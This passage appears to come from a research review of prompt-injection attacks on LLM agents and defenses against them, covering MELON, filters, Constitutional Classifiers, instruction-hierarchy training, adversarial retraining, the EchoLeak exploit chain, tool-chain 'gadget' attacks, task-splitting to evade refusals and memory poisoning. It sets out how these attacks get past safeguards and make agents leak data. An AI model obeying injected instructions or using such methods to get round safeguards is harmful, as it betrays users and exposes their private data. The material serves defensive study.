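Information about how the defense worked did help the attack on MELON. The search program succeeded in 76% of scenarios on the model Llama 3.3 70B without any information about MELON. When the researchers gave it the details, it found injections that took effect only during the real run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

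In the human contest, MELON cut the success rate of attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning from 11.1% of submissions to 0.4%. But for GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting, the rate was 1.9% without MELON and 2.4% with it.

### What the attacks cost

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power and wrote that their aim was "not to study how hard it is to break any particular defense". That is a sensible way to test whether a defense is secure, but a defense that fails might still make attacks harder. Each of the four earlier mitigations against memory exploits would also fail such a test.

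The paper does contain some information about cost. These are the search program's results when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defense | Scenarios in which the attack succeeded | Median queries before success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Meta's PromptGuard | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Google's Model Armor | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 30 | 39% |
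| PIGuard | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | 89% | 20 | 58% |

With the filters, the median successful attack took about 1.6 to 3.5 times as many queries. These medians leave out scenarios in which the attack never succeeded, so they understate the effect, especially for PIGuard. But an automated attacker can easily make 46 queries instead of 13, while users of agents protected by PIGuard or Protect AI lost almost half of the tasks the agents would otherwise have completed.

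PIGuard may be more resistant mostly because it flags so much. Nasr and colleagues doubted that filters would stay this resistant if developers tuned them to an acceptable number of false alarms. Liu's later results support that doubt, since PIGuard caught almost none of AgentDojo's injections when its threshold allowed only 1% false alarms.

Attackers needed more attempts in the email contest. Teams that succeeded in the first round needed an average of 89 submissions to get past the text classifier, 159 for TaskTracker and 506 for the LLM judge. The number varied widely between teams, and these averages, too, leave out teams that never succeeded. In one setting, the attacker also had to make the assistant send out a figure from another email. With GPT-4o-mini as the assistant's model, 31.8% of the teams that tried this beat the LLM judge, and 16.6% beat all the defenses combined.

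Abdelnabi and colleagues then strengthened the defenses and ran a second round for five weeks. With all the defenses on, no submission succeeded against GPT-4o-mini. They changed several defenses at once and blocked close variants of earlier attacks, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. It is still the best evidence here that stacked filters can make attacks take more effort than attackers are able or willing to put in. The attackers did adapt, though. The original text classifier caught 60.4% of working attacks from the first round but only 42.5% of those from the second.

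Failed attempts are also riskier for an attacker who has to make them on the victim's system. Cowan could argue that anyone guessing a canary had to guess on the victim's machine, where every wrong guess caused a crash. Anyone can download many of the filters that Liu tested, although some require accepting a license. An attacker who knows which filter a company uses can tune an injection against a private copy, and the company will see only the finished version. If a filter runs only on its developer's servers, the developer has a chance to notice thousands of failed attempts.

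Attackers may not need much expertise for this tuning either. According to *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, AI coding assistants could read a defense's code, find its hidden assumptions and write attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%. The defenses tested included Data Sentinel and MELON.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The strongest evidence for filters comes from a system that Anthropic built to stop a model's own users from extracting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It was not designed to protect agents from outsiders. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for what the user wrote and another for what the model answered. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what the system should allow and forbid. The system increased computation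 by 23% and refused 0.38% of requests in real traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to the original Constitutional Classifiers. Attackers had beaten the original by splitting a harmful question into innocent-looking pieces, or by getting the model to answer in code words that the output classifier couldn't recognize as harmful without seeing the question. The new system evaluates each answer together with the question.

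False alarms also do less harm in the new design. A probe that needs little computing checks every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier that needs more. When the probe flags a harmless conversation, Anthropic usually has to do some extra computing, but the user still gets an answer. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of requests, and its computing overhead was 3.5% of the previous system's.

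In tests on saved jailbreak attempts, combining the probe with the classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, and their errors were more independent of each other. This fits Yang's finding that adding a different kind of check helps more than adding another LLM judge.

People hired to break the system spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions, and finding it took 30 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that worked on all eight questions. At the rate measured for the previous system, the same number of attempts would have produced about four serious vulnerabilities. The difference is encouraging, but the numbers are too small to measure the improvement precisely.

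Another reason for caution is that an intermediate version also withstood every attempt at a universal jailbreak in its contest, but experts outside the contest later found some using automated tools and considerable effort. The system's protection therefore seems to depend on how many attackers can make that effort. If few can, the classifiers have made attacks harder even though they can be broken.

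Attackers who get past these classifiers may also end up with a less useful model. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks that disguised questions and answers. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly without a disguise, but only 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with the other. A similar loss of ability would matter much less to someone hijacking an agent, who may only need it to forward one email, than to someone who wants help with a complicated weapon and needs the model to reason well.

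Filtering is also harder for agents because the danger of a request can depend on who wrote it. Detailed instructions for making nerve gas are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a classifier can learn to recognize the subject. A request to forward a file is harmless if it comes from the user and an attack if it comes from a stranger's email, even if the wording is identical. Real emails also often contain instructions meant for their human readers.

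A filter that is given the user's request has a better chance of telling these apart, but having the request has not been enough by itself. Liu gave two small LLM judges the user's request along with each tool result. With false alarms held at 1%, they caught between 54% and 78% of injections on the two agent benchmarks. The Horizon-Labs classifier caught more, even though it received only the tool result.

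## Training models to rank instructions and resist injected ones

Developers train models to prioritize instructions from some sources over others. Models can do this because the harness labels each piece of text with its source before passing it on. A filter often has to evaluate a request, such as one to forward a file, without information about who made it.

### The ranking

A language model that hasn't been trained to rank instructions may give a stranger's text as much authority as the developer's. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared this to a computer that runs every program with full control of the machine. The paper, from OpenAI, proposed training models to put the developer's instructions first, then the user's, and text from tools such as a web browser last. OpenAI later added a level at the top for its own rules.

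Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, gave the ranking an exact definition. Let B₀ be the set of all responses the model could give. Take the messages in order of rank, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that the i-th message allows. The set still open to the model after that message is

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any response in common, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

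The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one. If the developer says to keep a PIN secret and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model should ignore the user's request.

This definition alone doesn't rule out hijacking. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email, and the email asks the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent can do both, so the instructions don't conflict unless a higher-ranked one forbids forwarding. Wallace and colleagues closed this gap by training the model to ignore every instruction it finds in a web page or a tool's result. That rule is too strict for some real work, since users do ask agents to follow the steps in a document, and the researchers listed it as something to refine.

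Other papers have added levels to the instruction hierarchy. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes five levels and, during training, counts breaking a higher-ranked rule as a worse error than breaking a lower-ranked one.

### What training rewards

Wallace and colleagues trained a model on examples of when to obey a lower-ranked instruction and when to ignore one. To teach it when to obey, they split requests such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts and placed the parts at different levels. They then trained the model to respond as if the whole request had come from the developer. To teach it when to ignore instructions, they trained a second model to plant them in search results and rewarded it for confusing the first. The first model then learned to give the answer it would have given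 without the planted text.

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions made it more robust on every main test, by as much as 63%. Robustness also improved by up to 34% against types of attack left out of the training, including injections that arrived through tools other than a browser. Describing the ranking in the developer's instructions, with no extra training, worked much less well. The main side effect of the training was that the model refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks.

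Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A language model can grade the responses, but it makes mistakes that the model being trained may learn to exploit. The researchers therefore chose tasks that a short program can grade, such as including a certain word or not revealing a PIN. An attacking model writes a lower-ranked message meant to cause a violation, tests it on the current version of the model being trained and revises it within a fixed budget. The model being trained is rewarded if its response passes the program's check.

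A model can do well on such tasks by refusing anything that mentions a password. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that only look forbidden and counted a refusal as a failure. Without these requests in training, the average score on tests of needless refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) extends the idea of checkable answers by pairing two conflicting text-processing instructions and running each as a program. The two outputs give the model one response to prefer and one to avoid.

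### Why the result is a tendency

All of this training adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred response more likely, but it doesn't add a check to the agent. The source label influences the next word, but so does the wording of an injection.

Wallace and colleagues thought their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks. To test their model, a retrained GPT-5-Mini, Guo and colleagues froze it and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate started low and climbed gradually. Adding a second model to check each response kept the rate lower.

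The ranking also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training makes a model more likely to obey text that carries a high-ranking label. Researchers have made text from tools look as if it came from a higher-ranked source by forging the markers that separate sources. Control-flow integrity also depends on its labels, but Abadi and colleagues could require that those labels appear nowhere else in a program's code. A model reads its labels in the same stream as untrusted text, so the harness has to keep imitations out, and the model may still respond to a convincing one that gets through.

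### Retraining on the attacks that work

Developers now attack their own agents and train them to resist in a repeating loop. For its browser agent, Atlas, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to hijack the agent. The attacking model can test draft injections in a simulator, which returns the agent's reasoning and actions. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find weaknesses before they do. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case in which a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a planted email and instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

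OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that worked. In December 2025 it released a retrained version to all Atlas users after its attacker had found a new class of injections. The company did not give attack success rates from before and after the retraining, so it is unclear how much the training helps. OpenAI calls the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and aims to keep making attacks harder.

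Google built a similar loop for Gemini 2.5 and published figures in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Automated attackers wrote injections that made the model leak private data in simulated conversations. For each successful injection, the researchers added a warning about private information to the conversation to elicit a safe response. They then trained the model on the responses that ignored the injection and did what the user wanted.

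The benefit depended heavily on whether the attacks were old or new. Injections written for Gemini 2.0 succeeded on 18% of 1,799 prompts, down from 92%. The researchers then used their automated attacks to tune new injections against Gemini 2.5. The figures below are the share of test conversations in which an injection made the model leak a passport number.

| Tool misused in the attack | Attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
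|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Retraining stopped nearly all Beam Search attacks, which add strings of random-looking text. It was much less effective against TAP, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites an injection in ordinary prose and discards the least promising versions. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool, and TAP's success rate nearly halved for email but barely fell for the calendar. Two tools are too few to prove that the protection was specific to email, and the other attack methods became less successful against both.

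Google's researchers thought Gemini 2.5's greater ability had probably limited the gains against attacks in ordinary language. A model that follows instructions better may also follow injected ones better.

TAP also reached these rates with fewer queries. It made 2,160 for each tool on Gemini 2.5, compared with 2,700 for email and 4,320 for the calendar on Gemini 2.0. Against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash, the researchers had created a highly successful injection for less than $10. If queries to the newer model cost a similar amount, the calendar attack was still cheap.

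Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5's prompt cut TAP's success rate with the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning cut it to 10.8% on the older Gemini 2.0, which had not had the new training. In this scenario, a few sentences telling the model not to reveal private information did more than retraining. But the warning is blunt, because users sometimes want an agent to share private information, for instance to book a flight.

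### Thousands of attacks, few strategies

Retraining a model on successful attacks resembles patching software flaws as attackers find them. Each round of retraining protects the model more if it learns to resist the whole strategy behind an attack and not just one wording of it. One such strategy is to get the model to drop the user's request by claiming that the task is already finished.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), a study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm, ran two published attack tools against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the model at least once in 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer hijacked it in 33.39% of the tasks and produced 4,282. The researchers used reinforcement learning to retrain one copy of the model on each set of injections. They then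 attacked both copies with three methods not used in training, two of which could revise an injection about 250 times per task.

The larger collection produced the weaker defense. The most successful of the three methods hijacked the PISmith-trained copy in 47.5% of the 40 test tasks and the RL-Hammer-trained copy in 27.5%. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) gives the counts as 19 and 11. The researchers chose these tasks because simple attacks already worked on them when Qwen3-4B had no protection, so the percentages don't estimate how often an agent would fail in general use.

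He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and with supervised training, in which a model learns from recorded good behavior. PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons. The gap was eight tasks in the first comparison but only one or two in the others, so the evidence that more attacks can make a defense worse comes largely from one comparison. The results better support a weaker claim, that a tool which finds many more attacks may bring no clear benefit to the defender.

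The researchers attribute this to both tools finding a few strategies and reusing them. Each tool has a mechanism to encourage variety, but it measures differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool could satisfy its mechanism by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

To measure how varied the attack strategies were, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each injection redirected the agent, then reduced the descriptions to 32 recurring strategies. They scored how fully those strategies explained a separate set of published injections, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For RL-Hammer's attacks on Qwen3-4B, the score leveled off at about 0.20, even as RL-Hammer found more attacks.

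The researchers' own attack tool, part of a system called PIPETTE, gets an extra reward for finding new kinds of injections. For a successful injection, this reward is 1 − E, where E is a score for how well the known strategies explain it. A failed injection gets nothing, so writing nonsense doesn't increase the tool's reward. The tool's score on the separate set rose to about 0.60. When the researchers retrained the models on its collection with the same reinforcement learning as before, the worst hijacking rate was 20% for Qwen3-4B and 10% for Llama.

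PIPETTE also had the largest collection, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B. Size alone is an unlikely explanation, since the size of PISmith's collection hadn't helped, but the tools differed in other ways. The researchers don't claim that a lack of variety is the only cause, and nobody has checked the language model's scores against human judgments.

The full PIPETTE system also changes the retraining. It trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the latest tool result contains an instruction and whether every planned tool call serves the user's request. The basic reward is 1 if the agent completes the user's task without carrying out the injected one, and 0 otherwise, so an agent that stops as soon as it suspects an injection gets no reward. Another reward, applied to individual words, favors those the model would be more likely to write after a warning to ignore the injection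 than after an order to follow it.

The table gives the share of the 40 tasks in which the stronger of the two adaptive attacks succeeded.

| Model | Before PIPETTE | Another trained defense | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70% | 30% (SecOPD) | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | none tested | 10% |

OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B comes with instruction-hierarchy training. Attacks still succeeded against it in 37 of the 40 tasks before He and colleagues retrained it, so the hierarchy training alone gave it little protection here.

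PIPETTE achieved this without making agents worse at ordinary tasks. With no attack present, Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of them after the training, up from 61.9% before. Supervised training on the other tools' attacks, by contrast, cut Llama's completion rate from 40.2% to about 16%.

The attackers in these tests were weak by current standards. A model with four billion parameters wrote the injections without any information about how PIPETTE worked. The much better-equipped attacks by Nasr and colleagues beat earlier trained defenses almost every time, and He and colleagues acknowledge that attackers with a larger budget might succeed more often. They also ran only one round of attack and retraining, which can't reveal weaknesses that the retraining creates.

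### One attempt and many

For commercial models, most figures come from system cards, the safety documents developers publish with a new release. These figures mean little without the number of attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100. Rivals such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro had rates as high as 92%.

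If the attempts were independent, the success rate would have reached about 99% by then, so repeated attempts apparently don't succeed in some scenarios, as in CAISI's tests. An attacker who needs a particular agent to take a particular action may therefore fail no matter how often they try, while one who can choose among many targets has better odds.

Anthropic's later models did better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, gives an attack success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and close to zero for 100. These figures come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, with 19 scenarios. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, although its results on coding and computer-use safety fell between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 5 later had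 an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, as mentioned earlier.

These results can't be read as a single trend, because the setting can matter more than the model, as it did in VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6, and because developers change their tests between releases. For example, Anthropic said that Sonnet 5 resisted injections better than Sonnet 4.6, but based this partly on a new benchmark.

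Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker can adapt. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li used language models to attack Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model in 21 scenarios. The attacker could read each reply and change its approach, while the defending model started fresh each round. Attacks succeeded in 0–1% of cases in the first round and in 8.3–19.0% over 15 rounds, so a one-round test would have made all three models look nearly immune.

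Jain and colleagues also found that three attacking models together produced up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. This is a problem for developers that rely on their own automated attacker, because outsiders with different models will probably find attacks it missed. The result also suggests that using several attacking models in the loop would be an easy improvement.

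### Whether each generation costs more to hijack

A falling success rate on a fixed set of attacks may only show that new models resist old attacks. To measure how much harder attacks have become, researchers have to give attackers the same resources against both models and let them develop new attacks from scratch. Google came close to doing this, and found the newer Gemini considerably harder to hijack with some methods but barely harder with TAP and the calendar tool.

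Guo and colleagues ran a similar comparison with human attackers. They recruited 127 remote workers to attack GPT-5-Mini before and after the new training, and offered bounties for successful attacks.

| Model | Tasks in which the attacker succeeded | Success rate per attempt | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 1.5% | 33 |
| After training | 11.7% | 0.4% | 52 |
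| After training, with a second model checking responses | 7.1% | 0.2% | 43 |

The workers tried harder against the trained model but succeeded less often. At these rates, one success took about 67 attempts before the training and 250 after it. Some people would give up because of that increase, but it would make little difference to an automated attacker. The attacker that Guo and colleagues trained kept improving throughout the results they reported.

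The workers, however, were trying to make the model break rules such as keeping a PIN secret, not to hijack an agent through a document. On OpenAI's internal test of agent injections, the trained model's score rose from 44% to 100%, but that test used a fixed set of attacks. On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark that includes injections, the score rose only from 88% to 91%. The fourfold increase is therefore the best available estimate of how much more work an attacker must do when a model is trained to rank instructions, although it was measured on a problem related to agent hijacking rather than on hijacking itself.

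The cost of an attack also depends on whether the attacker can reuse an injection. In Google's tests, 18% of the prompts still worked unchanged on the next model generation. Google also tested eight defenses built from prompts and filters around Gemini 2.0, using three attack methods on each. In eight of the 24 combinations, injections written for the unprotected model succeeded more often than those tuned against the defense. The researchers suspected that these defenses had made it harder to guide the automated search for better injections, without making the model much safer.

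Attacks transfer less predictably between different companies' models. In CAISI's competition, attacks that beat robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones. Jain and colleagues found that models of similar overall strength can have different weaknesses. Overall, attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, a difference too small to show which is more robust. But in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4 and the Gemini model. The order of the three models also varied widely between scenarios, with an agreement score of 0.21 on a scale where 1 means the same order every time. A company that chooses a model by its average score may therefore pick the weakest one for its own use.

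Attacks are much easier to reuse within one model because every customer gets the same trained weaknesses, whereas address randomization gave each computer a different secret. In Google's calendar test, one method succeeded in 94.6% of conversations, even though each had a different history and different private data. An attacker can practice on their own account and then send the finished injection to many people who use the same agent.

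The developer can also replace the model for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with Atlas. Microsoft's exploit figures suggest that such fast updates are valuable, but they work best against injections that attackers use widely enough for the developer to notice. Someone who saves an injection for a few chosen victims can keep using it until the developer's own attacker happens to find the same strategy.

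## EchoLeak and other attacks that combine several steps

Even if an injection hijacks the model, the surrounding application may block the resulting action, and the attacker then needs another step. Writers on agent security use "chain" or "composition" for at least three things: getting past several defenses in a row, combining permitted tool calls into a forbidden result, and planting content in an agent's memory for later use. One attack can do all three, but they call for different defenses, and some resemble return-oriented programming (ROP) more closely than others.

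### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider with no access to a company's Copilot could make it send out private data by emailing an employee. The employee didn't have to click anything, only ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

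Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on Aim Labs' disclosure, describe three protections that stood in the way:

- a classifier that screened text for injections before the model received it;
- a filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers;
- a browser rule, called a content security policy, that allowed Copilot's page to load images only from approved addresses.

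The attack got past all three defenses. The classifier missed the email because the email looked like a message to a human colleague. The filter did not recognize every way of writing a link. The browser rule blocked requests to the attacker's server but allowed requests to Microsoft's services, and one of those services forwarded a request containing the stolen data to an outside address.

The attack could take anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, the emails and files Copilot had retrieved, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the company, according to the discoverers' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). Ravia adds that the attack email could also stop Copilot from citing it as a source, which would have hidden the email's part in the answer.

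Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and disclosed it on June 11 as CVE-2025-32711. The one-sentence public description, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), calls the flaw a command injection. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft said nobody had exploited it against customers, so EchoLeak is evidence of what skilled researchers could do.

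The discoverers' pages differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia knew of no setting that would have prevented the attack, but Aim Labs' Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, says companies could configure Copilot to ignore outside email. That setting would have removed the attacker's way in, but it would also have stopped Copilot from helping with outside email.

### What each layer cost the attackers

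According to Ravia, the researchers added steps to the attack as they ran into protections. To steal data through a link that the employee clicked, they had to get past the classifier and the link filter. To steal it without a click, they also had to get past the browser rule, which meant searching the approved services for one that would relay a request. After what Ravia calls "tedious digging", they found one, but it required the employee to accept an invitation. They kept looking until they found another that didn't.

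The researchers therefore needed some of the steps to get past the defenses, and they added the rest because they wanted the attack to work without a click. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on the same product that did need a click. An emailed injection made Copilot collect data from the user's inbox and hide it in a link. The flaw was found in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July.

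Aim Labs got past the classifier with careful wording, but getting past the browser rule required knowledge of Microsoft's services and a weakness in one of them. The second step seems to have taken more effort, but Aim Labs did not publish the hours or money spent on either. It also reported no success rate, because EchoLeak was a demonstration, not an experiment. The closest measurement comes from the email contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues, but the defenses there tried to stop the injection itself, and none blocked the route for sending data out.

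EchoLeak is more like the exploit chains used against phones than like ROP. Only its last step resembles code reuse. The browser rule checked whether an address belonged to a trusted service but not what that service would do with the request, much as non-executable memory allows a jump to any existing library function.

Attackers can use the same general plan against other products. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended version of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". Amazon's business assistant, Amazon Q, had also let data leak through links, so Amazon stopped displaying them. The ShadowLeak attack used a crafted email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a connected Gmail account and visit a web address containing the results. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might not have recorded it. OpenAI fixed the flaw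 in August 2025, within about two months of the report.

The particular bypasses are much less portable. A phrasing that fooled Microsoft's classifier might fool another, but the gap in the link filter and the Microsoft service the attack used were specific to Copilot. Microsoft could also fix them for every customer at once.

Ravia proposed the name "LLM scope violation" for untrusted text that makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent, hoping that a precise name would lead to a better defense. Ravia cites the term "stack overflow" as a precedent, which helped engineers develop canaries that "make exploitation impossible in most circumstances". This overstates the protection canaries provide, since attackers have bypassed them in several ways. The precedent suggests only that a defense aimed at one narrow attack pattern can stop that pattern while leaving similar ones open.

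### Chains of permitted tools

An attack that chains tools together doesn't have to break any protection, because the agent is allowed to make every call in the chain. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) looked for tools that could be used in such attacks among those that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Stealing data takes a tool that brings in outside text, one that reads private data and one that sends data out. They collected 12,230 tools, had a language model sort them by their descriptions, and ran the promising ones. They confirmed that 1,062 tools, or 8.7%, could do at least one of these jobs, and called these tools gadgets.

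Zhao and colleagues then built ten chains, nine of them by randomly combining popular tools from different suppliers, and ran each ten times. Each chain started from a single planted text. Nine chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 runs succeeded. The chain that never worked combined tools for reading web pages, fetching work plans and naming music collections, which there was little reason to use together.

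The agent in these tests had no added defense, and the researchers had set it to act without asking the user for confirmation, so the models' own training was the only protection. When the researchers tried one attack chain with seven models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked nothing in 75 runs each, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in more than 70% of theirs. They used only three wordings of the attack and tuned none of them to a particular model, so the two perfect scores are weak evidence of how those models would do against a determined attacker.

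Park draws the most direct comparison with ROP in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, published by the security company Trend Micro. Park calls an injection "return-to-tool" if it makes an agent use its approved tools against whoever it works for. The tools correspond to ROP's gadgets, and the attacker's text corresponds to the chain that connects them. In one demonstration, a support ticket made an agent encrypt every customer's email address in a database. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* reports that this attack worked with six models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4.1.

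The comparison explains why ordinary permissions and monitoring can miss such an attack, since the agent is allowed to make each call. But almost any harmful hijacking fits the definition, because an agent can act only through tools. Injected machine code also had to call the operating system's functions to do anything useful, but it wasn't considered code reuse.

ROP was a response to non-executable memory, which stopped attackers' own instructions from running. The attacks by Park and by Zhao and colleagues still depend on the agent following the attacker's own instructions, so they are closer to code injection on a machine without non-executable memory. The attacker also has less control than in ROP, because a model may refuse a step or fail to combine two tools correctly, whereas a processor continues from whatever address it receives.

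### Splitting a task to avoid refusal

Combining steps is more clearly a response to a defense when the model would refuse the whole task. *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of long attacks, includes chains of tool calls for tasks that an agent would refuse if asked directly. In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much splitting a task helps the attacker. Their software planned sequences of two to six tool calls in which only the last did harm, and checked that each sequence worked in a simulated environment. It then wrote a conversation in which the agent had already taken the harmless steps. A language model had up to three messages to persuade the agent to take the final one.

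Across 483 cases and eight agents, the attack succeeded in 91.2% of cases on average. In 390 of those cases, the full method succeeded 95.1% of the time, compared with 72.8% for a single message directly requesting the same goal, so splitting the task helped, but most of these attacks worked without it.

Splitting the attack into steps made a bigger difference when the attacker knew less. Li and colleagues repeated the test on 32 tasks with real file and browser tools, giving the attacking model only descriptions of the tools and leaving it to discover the rest. The model succeeded 35.5% of the time with a chain prepared in advance and 12.5% without one.

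The tested defenses were additions to the agent's instructions. Telling GPT-4.1 to weigh harms against benefits before each call cut the attack success rate on the first message from 87.4% to 58.6%, but the rate rose to 86.7% by the third message. Safety rules distilled from earlier attacks worked better over three messages, with a rate of 78.1%. Attackers who received the exact text of a defensive prompt did worse, because they began arguing with the defense and gave the agent new reasons to refuse.

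In this study, the attacker is the user, or someone who has taken over the user's account. An outsider who plants one document can't carry on such a conversation or invent its history. The results therefore show that agents judge steps separately, which is the weakness a composition attack depends on, but they don't measure agent hijacking.

### Is there a general toolkit?

None of the tool-chain studies shows anything as general as Shacham's gadgets. The catalogue by Zhao and colleagues comes closest, though it mainly serves one goal, stealing private data. Building it took 255 hours of automated analysis and 214 hours of manual checking, whereas Shacham's program searched a library in 1.6 seconds.

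Attackers could still reuse that work against many targets, because companies often install the same tools. Of the 370 tool packages that contained at least one gadget, 82 had more than 100 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity. The attacker in this study didn't need to know which files a victim had. But a chain also needs a text that gets a particular model to use the gadgets, and attackers have to change that text as models change.

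An attacker may also not need a general toolkit. Two tools in the catalogue could do all three jobs, one of them because it ran any command the agent gave it. Anyone who hijacks an agent with such a tool can already run arbitrary programs. Roemer and colleagues made a similar concession about ROP on ordinary computers.

### Instructions planted in memory

Many assistants keep notes from one conversation to the next. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one email could plant an instruction in those notes that would take effect much later. A simulated email assistant read the attacker's email once and then handled up to 100 harmless sessions. The user then mentioned something private, such as income or an illness. The attack counted as successful if the assistant emailed all the personal details in that message to the attacker.

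An automated search tuned the emails separately for each type of memory and each defense, and the researchers tested the best ones on new conversations. After 100 harmless sessions, the attack on assistants without defenses succeeded in 80–100% of runs against Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on how the assistant stored its memories, and in 15–85% against GPT-5-mini.

The researchers tested four defenses that restrict the memory system. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last column is the average success rate on seven types of ordinary task when the assistant stored its past conversations in a searchable index.

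| Defense | Successful attacks, across types of memory | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80–100% | 99% |
| Save only what the user wrote | 5–10% | 89% |
| Save nothing from sessions that read outside content | 0–5% | 71% |
| Limit each memory to 80 characters | 20–85% | 89% |
| Block sending in sessions that involve outside content or memories derived from it | 0% | 71% |

The length limit did worst because the search could find instructions short enough to fit. Some serious losses don't show up in the averages. For example, the rule that blocks sending stopped every attack but also prevents the assistant from reading an email and answering it in the same session.

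In October 2026, Leong tested the two stages of such an attack separately on 29 commercial model versions. Seven of them sent a confidential document to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so less often. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly didn't save the attacker's instruction. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked nothing in 40 runs each when the user asked only for a draft of the email. When the user asked the agent to send the email, GPT-5.4 leaked the document in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20. Newer models weren't reliably safer, since GPT-5 leaked the document in one of ten runs and GPT-5.1 in all ten.

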